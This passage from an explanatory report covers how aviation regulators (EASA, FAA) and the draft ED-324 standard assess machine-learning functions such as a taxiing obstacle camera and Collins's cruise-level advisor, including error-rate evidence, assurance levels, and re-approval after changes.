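Error rates, proofs, tests on the aircraft computer and monitors each deal with part of the risk. The developer has to combine these results into an argument that the aircraft will be safe with the function installed, and the regulator has to accept it. For each failure condition, the developer states how much risk the rules allow, what evidence shows that the function stays within that limit, what problems remain, and how operators must restrict its use.

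### Building the acceptance argument

In the taxiing example where crews have come to depend on the camera's alerts, a missed obstacle is a major failure condition, and the model may miss at most 1.25% of obstacles. Suppose engineers test it on 2,000 independent encounters and it misses 20:

| Light | Encounters | Missed | Measured rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1,600 | 8 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
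| Dusk | 400 | 12 | 3% | 4.8% |
| Both | 2,000 | 20 | 1% | 1.45% |

The overall rate of 1% is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 1.45%, so the test does not support the claim for all conditions combined. It does support the claim for daylight alone. Splitting the results by lighting conditions, like the rest of the test plan, has to be decided before engineers see the results.

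Limiting the camera to daylight settles one line of the argument. The complete argument needs a line for every failure condition, including these:

| Failure condition | Allowed risk | Evidence | Open problem | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle (major) | 1.25% of obstacles | At most 0.9% missed in daylight | Too many missed at dusk | Daylight only |
| False alert (minor) | One per 1,000 taxi runs | One in 5,000 recorded runs | A new type of taxiway marking caused it | None |
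| Unannounced loss of alerts (major) | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Failure rates of the camera and computer, with a test image before each flight | The test image does not reveal a dirty lens | Crew checks the camera picture before taxiing |

A restriction is useful only if the aircraft or the crew can apply it. The aircraft can calculate the sun's height from the time and its own position, switch the alerts off at dusk and tell the crew. Nobody could apply a rule that limited the camera to obstacles resembling its training images.

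Developers of conventional software may leave a known fault uncorrected if they record it in an open problem report and show that it is acceptable. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE would allow this for learned models too, but developers would have to decide which errors count as problems. Suppose that six of the eight daylight misses were flat, empty baggage dollies, and that the test included only 30 dollies. The model would then have missed 20% of the dollies, and at an airport where most obstacles are dollies, its miss rate could approach 16 times the permitted rate. That pattern belongs in the argument as an open problem, even though the eight misses together are within the permitted rate.

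All the evidence also has to be about the same version of the model. If engineers measured the error rate of version 7 but searched for failures in version 6, they don't have a complete safety argument for either version. EASA therefore asks developers to keep the model, its data and the related records under version control, and to be able to reproduce them.

### A decision sequence

With the argument assembled, the developer and the regulator can work through five steps:

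1. Check whether the regulator accepts learned models at the assurance level that the function needs. If not, redesign the aircraft so that it relies less on the function, or reject the function.
2. Compare the evidence with the limit for every failure condition across the whole ODD. If the function meets every limit and the open problems are tolerable, accept it.
3. If it misses a limit only in conditions that the aircraft or crew can reliably recognise, and losing the function there is safe, restrict it to the remaining conditions.
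4. Otherwise, look for a change that would close the gap, such as better training data or an independent monitor. Redesign the function and repeat the checks that the change affects.
5. If no such change is practical, or nobody could collect the evidence needed to show that it worked, reject the function.

The assessment of the taxiing camera ends at step 3. If the camera had missed 3% of obstacles at all times of day, restricting the light conditions in which it is used would not have helped, and the developer would have gone on to step 4. A lack of evidence counts against the function in this sequence, so a developer who has no dusk images has to exclude dusk, just as if the model had failed at dusk.

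### EASA's route

EASA starts with a list of objectives that applies to every project. Issue 02 of its concept paper contains more than 50 on learning assurance for a model trained by supervised learning:

| Subject | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | 10 | Validate the requirements for the constituent |
| Data | 8 | Keep training, validation and test data separate |
| Training and testing | 16 | Provide generalisation bounds and check them on test data |
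| Implementation | 12 | Verify that conversion has not harmed the model's properties |
| Configuration, quality, reuse and surrogate models | 7 | Assess the impact before reusing a trained model |

The assurance level determines how many of these objectives a developer has to meet. EASA requires independent checking for some objectives and leaves others to the developer's discretion.

Developers may be unable to meet some objectives. The MLEAP project found that generalisation bounds for deep networks were inconclusive, so the developer of a camera-based detector may not be able to provide a useful one. Once the developer has planned all the other work, EASA requires it to judge whether it has adequately covered learning assurance and explainability, which means giving people understandable information about how the model produces its results. If it has not, it must add protection, such as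 a monitor with a traditional backup system. This protection can compensate for a weak generalisation bound, but EASA does not let developers use it to make up for gaps in the safety assessment, such as a failure to work out what a wrong output would do to the aircraft.

EASA says it initially excludes constituents that contain level A or B items because nobody has much experience of applying the guidance, and because some of the objectives for the highest levels have no accepted method of compliance yet.

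The concept paper is not binding, but EASA says certification projects already apply it through special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that the ordinary rules do not cover. So in practice EASA also settles details project by project, although each project starts from the same objectives.

EASA published its first proposal for binding rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September. In Halldale's article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

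The proposal sets general requirements, and a second proposal will apply them to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as its date, but in September Ryan still described it as a future step. The EU's AI Act adds some pressure. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act's duties for AI safety components in products covered by sector law apply from 2 August 2028. For civil aviation, Mondaq reports, the Act relies mainly on aviation law to impose those duties.

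Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's news brief *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA lists its guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no approval. This is weak evidence that EASA had not yet granted one, because the paper is a policy overview, not a record of certificates.

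### The FAA's route and the Recommended Cruise Level

The FAA works out what evidence is needed for each function individually. It records the question and the agreed answer in an issue paper, a document it already used for unusual designs before machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the FAA report published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

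Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function is the best-documented case so far. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function for the trial. The function only advises the pilot, who decides whether to follow it, so it needed level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins began by submitting a white paper that covered:

- the network's design and intended use, including its ODD
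- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, with its tools and settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements of the advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. They recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders (the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment). Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

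The function is easier to check than a camera-based detector because the network replaces an existing algorithm, which engineers can run to produce as many reference answers as they like. The network is a surrogate model, and its errors add to those of the original. If the algorithm is always within 500 feet of the best altitude and the network is always within 500 feet of the algorithm, the recommendation can be up to 1,000 feet from the best altitude. EASA's objectives for surrogate models cover both the accuracy of the original and the uncertainty the surrogate adds.

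The acceptance argument also depends on the pilot noticing bad advice. If an aircraft maker connected the recommendation directly to the autopilot, the case for level D would no longer hold, even if the network were unchanged.

The case is a limited precedent. DO-178C does not require structural coverage at level D, so Collins did not have to solve the problem that coverage reveals little about a neural network. The issue paper settles how to show compliance but does not approve a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and one of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence was.

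For later projects, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model to industry. It expects developers to set requirements for each one and show that the installed system meets them. The requirements below are illustrations for a cruise-level function, not Collins's own:

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision | Within 500 feet of the reference algorithm on the modelling data |
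| Behaviour | Recommends an altitude inside the ODD and gives no advice outside it |
| Expected error | Average error below 200 feet on new flights |
| Level of confidence | 95% confidence in the expected error |
| Sensitivity | A 1% change in weight moves the calculated altitude by at most 300 feet |
| Data completeness | Data for every band of weight and air temperature in the ODD |

The FAA defines any output for an input inside the ODD as intended behaviour, and any output for an input outside it as unintended. By that definition, the brake network's missing warning was intended behaviour with a large error. The developer would have to catch it with the other requirements, and a rare failure can have little effect on an average error.

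A developer in Europe knows most of the objectives in advance, although there may be no accepted way to meet some of them. In the United States, a developer has to settle only the requirements for its own function, but the regulator may decide differently on the next one. A company that wants to sell in both markets may have to do much of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this could make machine learning too expensive to use, and they want the two regulators to run joint projects and accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement.

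### The ED-324/ARP6983 standard

The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324, is meant to bring the two routes together. Both regulators already accept DO-178C for software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues hope they will accept ED-324 too.

The standard adds a layer, the machine-learning constituent, between the aircraft's systems and the individual pieces of software and hardware, which engineers call items. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a constituent may contain several items, such as the program that prepares a camera image and a chip that runs the network. It may also be only part of one item, such as a small network inside a flight management program.

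Developers write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, collect and prepare the data, and design and train the model. They check that the requirements are right and that the data and model meet them. Then they build the software and hardware items under DO-178C and DO-254, which stay unchanged. Finally, they verify that the installed model still performs like the trained one, which tests of the separate items cannot show. The severity of the possible failure conditions determines which objectives apply.

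The draft covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. Developers still carry out a functional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for level A or B. For ground-based air traffic systems, the draft is more permissive than EASA's Issue 02, which initially also excludes the equivalent of level C.

The draft standard leaves out security and human factors. Leaving out human factors matters for functions such as the taxiing camera, where most of the danger came from how crews used the alerts. A developer could meet every objective in the standard without checking whether pilots who get the alerts still look outside.

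In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. Publication seems to have been delayed. EUROCAE's annual report, published that June, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The working group's web page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

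The limits will probably stay in the first issue. EUROCAE plans a separate report for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking. It also wanted the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from a wide range of applications. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on how the finished model performs. A careful process can produce a poor model, but developers also need evidence about the process because tests of the finished model cannot demonstrate very low error rates in any practical time.

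### Whether the limits are too strict or too loose

EASA's initial limit depends on how severe a failure would be, not on how thoroughly engineers can check the model. EASA would exclude a small collision-avoidance network at level B, even though engineers could compare it with its lookup table in every part of the ODD. At level C, EASA could accept a camera network with millions of weights, although no solver can examine it across its ODD. The limit conflicts with Cofer's view that developers could seek approval for the simplest networks even at level A, and with the Aerospace Industries Association's call for equal treatment of machine learning. A limit can also lead to deaths if it excludes a function that would have prevented accidents.

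Under EASA's proposed Issue 03, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its assurance level reduced by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026). EASA (2026) took comments on Issue 03 until 12 August, so the proposal could still change. It would also be hard to apply, because a developer would need good evidence of the function's benefit in service before it had entered service.

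The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI on aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system, and that systems whose workings nobody can understand or trace are unsuitable. It also opposes giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. Pilots have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, but the argument about evidence doesn't depend on that interest, because even at level C, where failures can injure people, there is no equally good replacement for requirements tracing and structural coverage in learned models.

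Each side is most convincing about a different kind of model. If engineers have checked a small numerical network in every part of its ODD, excluding it from level B is hard to justify except as a temporary precaution while regulators gain experience. Allowing camera-based functions even at level C seems too lenient unless an independent source catches most of the dangerous errors. Regulators would learn how to handle the paperwork from more level D projects like Collins's, but would get little evidence about either dispute.

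### When a change means screening again

EASA told Halldale that developers should introduce new models through a controlled, documented change process. Under the ordinary rules, the authority examines major design changes more closely than minor ones. EASA expects that design organisations may need new criteria for classifying changes to AI functions. Retraining can change a network's outputs without changing its code, so the amount of changed code is a poor guide to the risk.

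What the developer has to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels in the test data | Error rates and any limits calculated from them | Proofs that did not use the labels; timing |
| Retrained weights | All tests, searches and proofs of the model, and the monitor's tests | Hazard assessment; timing, if the layout is the same |
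| New network layout | As for retrained weights, plus code checks and timing | Hazard assessment |
| New airports or weather | ODD, data coverage, and tests in the new conditions | Results for the old conditions |
| New camera or lens | Data coverage, error rates, robustness and closed-loop tests | Proofs about the unchanged network |
| New computer or compiler | Comparison with the trained model, and timing | Accuracy results, if every output matches |
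| New display, crew procedure or automatic action | Reliance assessment, severities and acceptable error rates | Measured error rates |

A change in the last row can invalidate an approval even if the model stays the same. If the aircraft maker connects the taxiing camera to the brakes, the camera still misses 0.5% of obstacles in daylight, but false alerts now stop the aeroplane, so the limit on false alerts must be much lower.

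After retraining, the developer should compare individual errors as well as totals. Suppose the old model was wrong on 100 of 10,000 test cases and the new one is wrong on 80. If both models are wrong on 30 of the same cases, the new model has corrected 70 errors and introduced 50 new ones. The overall error rate has fallen, but the new errors could all involve one type of object, such as fuel trucks. The developer also needs test data that it did not use to guide the retraining.

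Moving an unchanged model to another aircraft also counts as a change. EASA asks developers to assess the impact before they put an existing model into a new constituent. A runway detector approved on an airliner may receive images taken from a different height and angle on a business jet, and the crew may rely on it differently.

The surroundings can change even when the aircraft does not, such as when an airport repaints its taxiways or buys a new type of baggage cart. EASA therefore wants organisations to keep monitoring the function in service and to resolve the problems they find. A fleet of 50 aeroplanes that each taxi 12 times a day would make 18,000 taxi runs in 30 days. At the permitted rate of one false alert per 1,000 runs, it would have about 18 false alerts. The chance of 30 or more in a month would be less than 1% at that rate, so such a month would be a good reason to investigate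 and perhaps to suspend the function at the airports concerned. Missed obstacles are harder to count, because crews cannot report obstacles they did not see. To find them, engineers have to check a sample of the recorded images for obstacles that produced no alert.
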